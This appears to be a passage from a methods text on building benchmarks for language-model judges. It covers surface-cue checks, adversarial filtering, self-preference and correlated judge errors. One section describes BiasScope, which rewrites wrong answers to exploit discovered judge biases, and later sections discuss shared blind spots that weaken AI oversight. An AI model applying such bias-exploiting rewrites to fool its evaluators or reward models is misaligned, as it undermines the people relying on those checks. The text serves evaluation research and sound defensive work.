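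To avoid the ambiguity of a single both-order score, a benchmark can report the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, the share it gets wrong in both, and the share on which its choice changes with the order. On JudgEREVA-Standard, GPT-4o-mini was right twice on 61.0% of pairs, wrong twice on 19.9% and inconsistent on 19.1%. A judge that guessed separately in each order would be inconsistent twice as often as it was wrong twice. GPT-4o-mini was wrong twice slightly more often than it was inconsistent, so in many cases it had a definite preference for the worse answer, probably because a third of these pairs contain padding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong twice on 1.6% of pairs and inconsistent on 3.1%, which is close to the two-to-one ratio expected from guessing.

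Inconsistency between the two orders can hide another bias. When Mukherjee and Sitaram combined the verdicts from both orders on LLMBar, the average accuracy of their 50 judges fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. A judge that chooses by position alone is right about half the time, so position bias had been raising the average towards 50%. Removing that effect showed more clearly how often the judges preferred the longer, worse answer.

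### Predicting the label without reading the answers

Before releasing a set, the builder should test how well a simple statistical model can predict the gold label from surface features alone, such as the difference in length, the number of headings, bullet points and bold phrases in each answer, and which answer comes first. The builder fits the model to most of the pairs and tests it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. With 350 test pairs, an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is compatible with chance. To check the procedure itself, the builder can shuffle the labels and repeat it. If the accuracy is then not close to 50%, there is a mistake in the procedure.

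Even length alone can be revealing. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well it predicts the labels of several public sets, and compared this with the average accuracy of their 50 judges over both orders:

| Set | Length alone, % | 50 judges, % |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80 | 46 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 70 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 62 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 55 |
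| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58 |

JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, an older collection of human preferences, pass this test. The figure for RewardBench 2 is surprisingly high. Its items have four answers each, and converting them into pairs may have contributed, so the check is worth repeating on the original items. The judges mostly failed to exploit the pattern, but training a judge on similar data could easily teach it to do so.

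A check on length and layout can miss other cues to which answer is better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) repeats a warning about the mathematics pairs in the original RewardBench, where the better answer often puts its result in a box and the worse one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A judge could learn this difference from a handful of examples, even though a program that counted only words and bullet points could miss it.

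The identity of the generator is a broader cue of the same kind. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a set of pairs in which systems describe people's emotions. A program given only the name of the system that wrote each answer scored 65.5, while one given only the lengths scored 56.1. Judges trained on the task scored 66.5 and 66.8, barely more than the program given only the names. Restricting the test to answers of similar length hardly changed this, because the systems were still identifiable by their styles and some won far more often than others. If a set uses several generators, the builder should therefore include their names among the cues measured. Taking both answers from one generator, as JudgeBench does, removes this cue.

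When the check beats chance, the builder has to rebalance the set. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, dropping 40 of those 70 leaves 30 pairs of each kind. Where the labels are based on correctness, rewriting some answers or collecting more pairs in which the shorter answer is better wastes less data. The builder should then repeat the check and compare the difficulty of the two kinds of pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed the length cue by balancing their pairs, but this created a difference in difficulty. This can happen if, for example, short answers win mainly when the long answer is obviously bad. They also found that their choice of instruction wording had revealed the correct answers, so the check should cover everything in the judge's input, including the instructions.

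A set that tests resistance to surface features is meant to fail this check, and LLMBar does. Such pairs are still useful if the builder adds others in which the same surface feature favours the better answer, and reports the two scores separately. RM-Bench includes both kinds for each prompt. A judge that always preferred plain answers would do well on the hard comparisons but equally badly on the easy ones, so no fixed style preference scores above 50% over all nine comparisons.

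## Keeping only the pairs that judges get wrong

Matching two answers for length and formatting removes some ways of guessing the better one, but it doesn't make the pair hard. To select hard pairs, a builder can run one or more judges on all the candidates and keep only the pairs that those judges get wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and the judges used for it are called filter judges. Suppose a builder pairs the correct leap-year sentence with each of its four damaged copies. If the filter judge rejects the copies with the invented rule, the overclaim and the omission but picks the copy with reversed logic over the correct sentence, only that last pair enters the benchmark.

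The method is quick and requires no theory of what makes a pair difficult. But the resulting set reflects the weaknesses of the judge used for filtering, so another judge's score depends partly on whether it makes the same mistakes.

### Filtering in earlier language benchmarks

Adversarial filtering began as a way to remove cues that give away the answer to a test question. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions, each with the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and four possible continuations. One continuation comes from a real video caption, and a language model wrote the other three. Without filtering, a program could have recognised the machine-written endings by their style, without understanding the scene.

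To prevent this, the team had the language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each scene. They trained simple classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones by features such as length and word choice. They then ran the classifiers on the rest of the data. When a wrong ending scored lower than the real one, they could swap it for a higher-scoring wrong ending. After many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the endings, and people could still answer 88% of the final questions correctly.

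*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version called AFLite, which deletes easy items and so needs no supply of replacements. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it in detail. A language model first converts each item into a list of numbers. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and has each one predict the labels of the items it did not see. Every item i then gets a predictability score:

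p(i) = correct predictions for item i / all predictions for item i

The algorithm deletes the items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and repeats this on the remaining items. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or the set reaches a minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, using three different models to produce the numbers. They then trained and tested models on each filtered version. The table gives accuracy in percent:

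| Model used for filtering | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| ESIM with GloVe, an older system | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 61.8 | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |

Stronger filters made the task harder for people as well as models, and human scores fell by up to ten points. The choice of filter also changed the gap between the two models. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, by 5.6 points on the set filtered with RoBERTa, and by 9.6 points on the set filtered with BERT, which was made from BERT's own weaknesses.

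Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 models in turn to filter the test items of four datasets. The models' ranking changed with the filter. A model usually fell several places when its own base version did the filtering, and never rose. Some of the instability was noise. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the strongest filter lowered every model's accuracy to between 35% and 45%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so a few items could change a model's rank. But noise alone would not make models fall so consistently on sets filtered by their own base versions.

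SWAG's classifiers were too simple to understand a scene, so when they succeeded, they had probably relied on a cue. A judge used to filter a benchmark can succeed that way, but it can also succeed by applying the calendar rule. Deleting the pairs it gets right can therefore remove evidence of its skill along with the easy cues.

### LLMBar's eight verdicts

Zeng and colleagues selected LLMBar's adversarial pairs by running four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders of presentation, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They dropped a pair if most of its verdicts were right.

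A candidate pair with four right and four wrong verdicts stayed in, so position bias alone could keep a pair in the set. If all four judges always picked the first answer, they would produce exactly this split, however easy the pair was. Requiring at least five wrong verdicts would have prevented this.

Zeng and colleagues warn that their filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT than for other judges. Their results allow a rough check, because LLMBar's natural pairs did not go through the filter. With the same written rules in the prompt, averaged accuracy in percent was as follows:

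| Judge | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 80.8 | 14.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 83.0 | 65.2 | 17.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 81.5 | 30.6 | 50.9 |

ChatGPT had the largest drop, which is consistent with the warning. It was within two points of PaLM 2 on the natural pairs but almost 35 points behind on the adversarial ones. However, LLaMA-2-70B was not used in the filtering and dropped nearly as much. Perhaps it would have misjudged the polished wrong answers without any filter, or perhaps it shares many of ChatGPT's weaknesses. Results on the candidates before filtering would help distinguish these explanations.

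A smaller experiment in the same study shows that it is hard to predict which judges a filter will hurt. The team wrote prompts that ask for an unhelpful answer, so that the helpful answer is the worse one, and again filtered the pairs with ChatGPT. On the remaining pairs, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT was right in 20.3% of its verdicts, the March 2023 version in 84.7%, and LLaMA-2-70B in 5.9%. Leaving ChatGPT out of the ranking would therefore not have removed the judge with the lowest score.

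### BiasScope and JudgeBench-Pro

JudgeBench-Pro adds a step before filtering, in which a model rewrites the worse answers to make them more tempting. The rewrites come from BiasScope, the system that looks for biases nobody has listed in advance. Lai and colleagues started it with seven known biases and ran it for up to four rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse answers in RewardBench so that each appeals to one of the known biases.
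2. The judge under study compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. Where it chose wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more of what swayed it.
4. The large model reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest and merges duplicates.
5. The system rewrites JudgeBench's worse answers to exploit each new bias, and adds the bias to the list if the judge makes more mistakes than before.

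The system recorded between 14 and 48 biases, or tendencies to favour something other than correctness, in each of seven small judges. Its last step accepts any increase in errors, however small. One bias recorded for Qwen3-8B raised its error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three of JudgeBench's 620 pairs. If a kind of rewriting had no real effect, chance would still produce an increase about half the time, so some of the recorded biases may not exist.

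Lai and colleagues built JudgeBench-Pro using ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They rewrote the worse answer in each of the 620 pairs ten times, which gave 6,200 candidates. The filter judge, Qwen3-32B, judged every candidate in both orders, and the team kept the 1,341 that the judge got wrong both times. Annotators then removed 163 of these because the two answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178 pairs.

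Requiring two wrong verdicts removes pairs on which Qwen3-32B was undecided and chose by the order of the answers. It also makes accidental mistakes less likely to count. But several of the 1,178 pairs can come from one original question, so the set provides less independent evidence than 1,178 unrelated pairs would. The filter may also have favoured questions that Qwen3-32B could not answer even before the rewriting.

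Lai and colleagues tested five other judges. GPT-4o chose the worse answer in 74.7% of cases, up from 36.7% on the original JudgeBench. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did best, with an error rate of 20.4%, up from 11.9%. The individual results show that the average error rate rose from 27.4% to 53.2%, an increase of 25.9 points. The paper's introduction reports this increase correctly, but a later passage gives 25.9% as the average error rate.

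An error rate of 74.7% is far worse than guessing. It can be this high because the filter kept only pairs on which another judge had firmly preferred the wrong answer, and GPT-4o evidently shares many of those preferences. Doubao shares fewer, and its error rate on the reasoning questions fell from 5.3% to 2.0%. These pairs are hard for judges that resemble Qwen3-32B in some respect, but not necessarily for other judges.

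Filtering probably accounts for much of the increase. When Lai and colleagues rewrote JudgeBench's worse answers to exploit biases that each judge was known to have, but didn't filter the results, the error rates of the seven small judges rose by only 6.9 points on average. The judges were different, so the comparison with 25.9 is only suggestive. Filtering also weakens the team's argument that biases found in a very small model carry over to strong ones. The strong models were tested only on rewrites that had already fooled Qwen3-32B, and some of the ten biases may account for few of those rewrites.

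Li and colleagues later ran their seven judges on both benchmarks. The first two columns give both-order accuracy in percent. The last column gives the average drop, in percentage points, across three measures: both-order accuracy on the full set, averaged accuracy on the knowledge questions, and averaged accuracy on the reasoning questions.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Average drop |
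|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 71.4 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 63.1 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4 | 15.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 11.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.8 | 8.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 7.5 | 28.6 |

The judges rank in the same order on both benchmarks, perhaps partly because none of them did the filtering, but the gaps between them changed a great deal. The two Claude models are two points apart on JudgeBench and 19 points apart on JudgeBench-Pro. Haiku 4.5 may be unusually easy to sway, or its mistakes may happen to resemble those of Qwen3-32B. Testing both models on all 6,200 candidates would show which.

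### What a filtered score measures

A simple example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose two judges each make mistakes on 200 of 1,000 pairs, so both score 80%. A builder keeps only the 200 pairs that the first judge got wrong. The first judge now scores 0%, and the second judge's score depends entirely on how many mistakes the two have in common:

| Judge | Mistakes in all 1,000 pairs | Score, % | Mistakes in the 200 kept pairs | Score, % |
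|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter judge | 200 | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| Second judge, independent mistakes | 200 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Second judge, half its mistakes shared | 200 | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| Weaker judge, independent mistakes | 300 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Random guessing | 500 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If the mistakes are independent, the second judge is wrong on 20% of the kept pairs, just as it is wrong on 20% of all pairs. If it shares half its mistakes with the filter judge, it is wrong on 100 of the 200. In general,

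score on the kept pairs = 1 − (mistakes shared with the filter judge) / (all the filter judge's mistakes)

Leaving the filter judge out of the ranking does not fully solve the problem, because judges that resemble it more closely can still score lower than weaker ones. In the table, the second judge shares half its mistakes with the filter judge and scores 50% on the kept pairs, no better than random guessing. The weaker judge makes 100 more mistakes overall but scores 70% on the kept pairs.

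The filter judge's score of 0% on the kept pairs assumes that it gives the same verdicts when run again. Judges often vary between runs, so the judge may get a pair right the second time if it missed it by chance the first time. Its score would then rise above zero without any change in its ability.

### Keeping every pair that any judge missed

A builder can avoid singling out one judge by running all the judges that the benchmark will rank and keeping each pair that at least one of them got wrong. This turns out to be much fairer to those judges. Suppose there are N candidate pairs, the builder keeps M of them, and judge j makes eⱼ mistakes. Every judge was right on every pair that the builder dropped, so all of its mistakes are still in the set. Its scores are

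on all candidates: 1 − eⱼ/N

on the kept pairs: 1 − eⱼ/M

The judge with the fewest mistakes comes first in both cases, so the ranking cannot change. Filtering widens the gap between any two judges i and j from (eᵢ − eⱼ)/N to (eᵢ − eⱼ)/M, a factor of N/M.

Li and colleagues made Hard-Empirical by keeping the 245 of JudgEREVA-Standard's 2,092 pairs that at least one of their seven judges got wrong. A one-point difference on the full set becomes a difference of about 8.5 points (2,092/245) on the subset.

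Filtering widens the gaps between judges' scores, which makes them easier to see on a chart but no stronger as evidence that one judge is better than another. A statistical comparison of two judges relies on the pairs that only one of them got right, and filtering adds no new pairs of this kind.

The guarantee covers only the order of presentation used for the selection. Li and colleagues selected the 245 pairs from verdicts given with the better answer first, but reported accuracy over both orders. A judge's mistakes with the better answer second could therefore fall outside the subset, and most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistakes on omissions did. On the full set, it was right in about 86% of its 1,046 verdicts on omissions, so it made about 145 mistakes. Only about 32 of these were on the 39 omission pairs in Hard-Empirical. Selecting pairs that any judge missed in either order would have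 kept all the mistakes.

Filtering also changed the mixture of errors. Each of the four error types makes up a quarter of the full set, but invented facts make up 62% of Hard-Empirical and reversed logic less than 7%, or 16 pairs. A judge's overall score on the subset therefore mostly measures how well it spots invented facts. Weighting the four types equally would correct the mixture, but it could also change the ranking, because a mistake on one of the 16 logic pairs would then count much more than a mistake on an invented fact.

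A bigger problem is that the finished set can favor new judges over the ones used to build it. Suppose a group of judges missed 120 of 1,000 pairs between them, and the best judge in the group missed 40. All 40 are among the 120 pairs kept, so that judge scores 67%. A new judge misses 50 of the 1,000, but only ten of those are in the set. It scores 92% and appears far better, although it is slightly worse. The benchmark leaves out its other 40 mistakes because none of the earlier judges made them.

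### A hard set built without judges' mistakes

To check whether their results depended on the filter, Li and colleagues built a second subset, Hard-Constructed, without looking at any judge's verdicts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make both answers less clear-cut in about 288 pairs. It added a minor flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse answer, while keeping the planted error. This worked for 139 pairs, though such changes can put the gold label in doubt.

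The table compares averaged accuracy, in percent, on the full set, the filtered subset (Hard-Empirical) and the constructed one (Hard-Constructed):

| Judge | Invented facts: full | Filtered | Constructed | Omissions: full | Filtered | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 92 | 81 | 86 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 82 | 77 | 93 | 71 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 76 | 72 | 92 | 56 | 38 |
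| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 73 | 67 | 94 | 62 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 57 | 56 | 95 | 67 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 41 | 42 | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 13 | 27 | 95 | 63 | 52 |

On invented facts, the seven judges rank in the same order on all three sets, so the filter did not create that ranking, but it exaggerated the gaps between scores. The best and worst judges are 30 points apart on the full set, 54 on the constructed subset and 80 on the filtered one. Filtering lowers GPT-4o-mini's score the most, probably because its mistakes put many of the pairs in the filtered subset.

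The omission results are less stable. On the filtered subset, Haiku 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points, which suggested that the cheaper model was better at detecting missing conditions. On the constructed subset, Sonnet led by three points.

Haiku already led by seven points on the full set, before any filtering, and with 523 omission pairs a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Haiku is probably better on the original omissions, and the filter probably made its lead look larger, at 11 points. The constructed subset has only 30 omission pairs, and each model's score on it has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is too few pairs to show whether Haiku's lead holds on harder omissions, or to rule out a real gap of seven or even 11 points.

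Hard-Constructed has its own limitation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the harder versions and was one of the seven judges tested. It ranked third overall, so it gained no obvious advantage.

### Filtering more fairly

The first precaution is to filter with judges that the benchmark will not rank. These judges don't have to be the strongest available. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered with the old ESIM system, RoBERTa still scored almost 14 points lower on the resulting set than on the original data. The builder should also name the filter judges and their versions, so that anyone who later tests one of them, or a closely related model, knows to treat its score with caution. Phang and colleagues similarly advise against using a filter model's own score to measure a set's difficulty.

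Using filter judges from several developers makes the set depend less on the errors of one model family. The builder then has to decide how many judges must miss a pair for it to be kept. Suppose three filter judges each make 200 independent mistakes on 1,000 candidates. At least one of them misses 488 pairs, at least two miss 104, and all three miss only eight. Requiring two misses is a reasonable compromise because it excludes pairs that only one model gets wrong but still leaves a usable number. Real judges share some mistakes, so more pairs would survive than in this example. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining diverse filter models, but they note that this costs much more to run. It also doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because each of their filters tended to select examples with them.

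The most useful precaution is to publish the unfiltered pool along with the selected pairs. Anyone can then test a judge on a random sample of the dropped pairs and estimate its score on the whole pool:

pool score = (share kept × score on kept pairs) + (share dropped × score on dropped pairs)

The judge that shared half its mistakes with the filter judge scores 50% on the 200 kept pairs and 87.5% on the 800 dropped ones, so its pool score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 87.5 = 80%, the same as the filter judge's. A sample of 100 dropped pairs would estimate the 87.5% to within about 6.5 points, enough to show that 50% badly understates the judge's accuracy on the full pool.

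The pool also lets a builder score new judges fairly. In the earlier example, the new judge scored 92% because 40 of its 50 mistakes fell outside the set. The builder can run the new judge on all 1,000 pairs and add the 40 that only it missed, bringing the set to 160. The new judge then scores 69% and the best earlier judge scores 75%, which restores their correct order.

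## When language models write the tests for language-model judges

Filtering lets judges' mistakes shape a benchmark at the end of its construction, but language models usually take part much earlier. For the leap-year pair, a model might write the correct sentence, change 400 to 200, rate how hard the change is to notice, and confirm that the original is better. If the same model is later ranked as a judge, this work can raise or lower its score, depending on which of these jobs it did.

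### How each job biases the result

A model that writes a benchmark's answers can score lower when it is later tested as a judge, because of its own mistakes. Builders who collect wrong answers by sampling from a model keep the questions it sometimes gets wrong, and it may well get them wrong again as a judge. Judges also tend to prefer text like their own. This preference roughly cancels out if the model wrote both answers, but it raises the model's score if it wrote only the better answer and lowers it if it wrote only the worse one.

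Planting the errors in a test set should mostly help a model when it later judges that set. A model that deliberately changes 400 to 200 can presumably identify 400 as correct, so it has a good chance of rejecting 200 as a judge. It also can't deliberately plant errors where it can't identify the correct fact, so the set leaves out its weakest subjects. Even its bad edits can raise its score. If it wrongly treats a harmless change as an error, the gold label will contain the same mistake, and the model will probably agree with that label when it judges the pair.

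The effect of rating difficulty is less predictable. If a model's ratings reflect what it finds hard itself, keeping only the highly rated errors works like filtering with that model and lowers its score. But a rater that already knows where the error is may be bad at guessing what a judge would miss. In JudgEREVA-Standard, GPT-4o's ratings had almost no relation to the judges' success, so they probably had little effect on GPT-4o's score.

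When a language model checks a benchmark's labels, deleting the pairs it disputes raises its own score and the scores of judges that share its mistakes. Suppose a builder has 1,000 correctly labeled pairs, the checker disagrees with 100 of the labels, and the builder deletes those pairs. The checker now scores 100% on the remaining 900. A judge whose 100 mistakes are independent of the checker's still scores 90%, but a judge that shares half of its 100 mistakes with the checker rises to 94%. Adversarial filtering has the opposite effect, lowering the scores of judges that resemble the filter judge.

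A checker can also approve a wrong label, and every judge with the same misconception is then marked correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided RewardBench 2 for this reason. The benchmark's factual labels depend on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, and the study tested judges from both model families.

### Swapping the generator

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of writing the answers by building a second version of JudgeBench from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. It has 270 pairs. The table gives both-order accuracy in percent:

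| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 | −19.5 |

Claude did much worse on its own pairs, but GPT-4o did slightly better on its own. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude, as the stronger model, makes mistakes that are harder for everyone to spot. Suppose Claude's pairs are d points harder for any judge, and each model loses g points on the pairs it generated. Moving from GPT-4o's pairs to Claude's then lowers Claude's score by d + g = 19.5 points. The same move lowers GPT-4o's score by d − g = 2.7 points, because GPT-4o loses the g points only on its own pairs. This gives d = 11.1 and g = 8.4.

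The calculation assumes that the penalty is the same for both models, and with sets of this size g could be from about 3 to 14 points. Claude's set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but reweighting the scores by subject accounts for only about half a point of Claude's drop in score and one point of GPT-4o's.

The penalty doesn't prove that models have trouble spotting their own errors. The builders chose questions that the generator had trouble with, so it might have judged the answers badly no matter which model wrote the wrong one. A builder could test this by keeping the questions and replacing Claude's wrong answers with another model's.

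GPT-4o wrote the errors in JudgEREVA-Standard, yet it ranked sixth of seven judges by averaged accuracy. Any advantage from judging its own errors was too small to put it near the top, but it may still have had one, because GPT-4o may be a weak judge that would have done even worse on another model's errors.

The second set of errors, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 200 of the questions, is a better test. If GPT-4o had benefited from writing the original errors, it should have lost more than similar judges when Claude's errors replaced them. The table shows how many percentage points each judge lost:

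| Judge | Invented fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 24 | 26 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the fairest comparison for GPT-4o, because the two scored almost the same on the original errors. Their scores also fell by the same amount on average, so there is no sign that GPT-4o had an advantage. With only 50 pairs of each type, though, an advantage of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

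Whether Sonnet 4.5 did unusually well or badly on its own errors depends on the measure. It lost the fewest points, 22, which might suggest that it recognized its own errors. But it also made the fewest mistakes on the full set, where it missed about 3% of invented facts, so a 22-point fall would multiply its mistakes by about eight. GPT-4o missed 20%, so its 38-point fall would roughly triple its mistakes.

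The judges' ranking was much more stable than their scores. Li and colleagues report rank correlations between the two sets of 1.00 for invented facts, 0.91 for reversed logic, 0.84 for overclaims and 0.93 for both-order accuracy. The correlation for omissions was 0.25, but the judges' scores on Claude's omissions were within 10 points of one another, so small differences could reorder them. Because the scores were less stable, a claim such as "this judge catches 80% of invented facts" means little without the name of the model that invented them.

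Style may also explain part of the fall in scores. The second set kept the original correct answers and replaced only the flawed ones, so a judge that preferred Claude's wording would have tended to favor the worse answer.

The strongest evidence that writing a test can help a judge comes from RankJudge, in which the generator plants a fault in a conversation. When Tang and colleagues swapped the generator, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked several places higher on its own conversations than on the other's. This is the opposite of the JudgeBench result, and it fits the idea that models recognize errors they planted but repeat errors they made unknowingly. However, GPT-5.5 had also checked the original pairs, which may partly explain its lead.

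### Tests that favor the model that wrote them

Researchers have also studied this circularity in tests for models that answer questions, where each cause is easier to measure separately. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests with answers in mathematics and language understanding, and then take one another's tests. The models generally did better on their own tests than on comparable human-made ones. The average gain was about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding.

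They then estimated how much of this came from the questions' topics, their style and wrong answers in the key. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and style for only 15% and 9%. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same answer when it takes the test, and so gets credit for it. The shares may differ for judges, which compare two answers instead of producing one. Still, the result suggests that a builder with limited time should check the labels before the generator's style.

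The biases can also add up when one model does several jobs. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four less widely used languages, then had all three translate every text into English. An independent scoring program ranked the translations from first to third. On average, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model put itself first.

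The bias was strongest in languages that the models write poorly. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and models translated their own repetitive text better than their rivals did. On ordinary chat prompts, GPT-4.1 favored itself by about 0.2 places in both English and Korean, almost as much as in Bemba, though Xu, Agrawal and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. Writing a benchmark in English therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias.

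### Preference leakage

Leaving the generator out of the ranking doesn't remove the advantage or disadvantage of related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge can favor a model just because that model learned from text the judge wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

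Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, its average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older judges from the same companies. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

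The judges mostly could not identify their own students' answers when asked. A small classifier trained on the text told the three kinds of student apart 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up recognizable habits. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics questions, where judgments depend more on correctness and less on taste.

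The risk is greatest when the generator wrote or rewrote only one answer in each pair. If GPT-4o polished only the worse answers, judges trained on GPT-4o's text would be especially likely to prefer them, and would score lower than equally capable judges with different training. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the builder can't simply exclude every related judge. It is safer to have one model write both answers in a pair.

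### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models can also share mistakes without having learned from one another. To measure this, one has to allow for coincidence, because two accurate models will usually be right on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

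Here two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge without a key tends to accept the answer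 it would have given, even when that answer is wrong. A model that checks labels will probably do the same.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying architecture.

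Recent judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different companies' models helped little, because the errors of leading judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

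Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of this. When a gold label names the wrong answer, every judge that picks the better one counts as mistaken. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent, judges with 92% accuracy would still show an error correlation of about 0.3. The 0.56 is therefore probably higher than the correlation between the judges' real mistakes, but a few bad labels can't explain all of it.

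### Errors that never enter the set

Suppose every available model wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. A model asked for the correct answer would write "Yes", and a model asked to plant an error would change it to "No". The checker would approve the pair with "Yes" labeled correct. Every judge would then choose "Yes", and the benchmark would report perfect accuracy on a question they all got wrong.

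When models both write and check a test set, an error can enter the set only if some model can produce it and the checking model can recognize it. If models make a mistake that none of them can detect, the checker either rejects the pair or approves the wrong label. Developers most need to know about these mistakes, because another model won't catch them in use either. Making the set larger doesn't help, since the extra pairs pass through the same models.

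Kohli's results suggest roughly how common such errors might be. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but on 29 of those they contradicted the human majority. If a benchmark builder used the unanimous verdicts as labels, about 9% of the labels would be wrong by the human standard, and all nine judges would still score 100%.

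Many of these items are open to interpretation, so some of the 29 may be reasonable disagreements rather than mistakes. But the example shows why a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Kohli estimates the number of independent judges that a panel is worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

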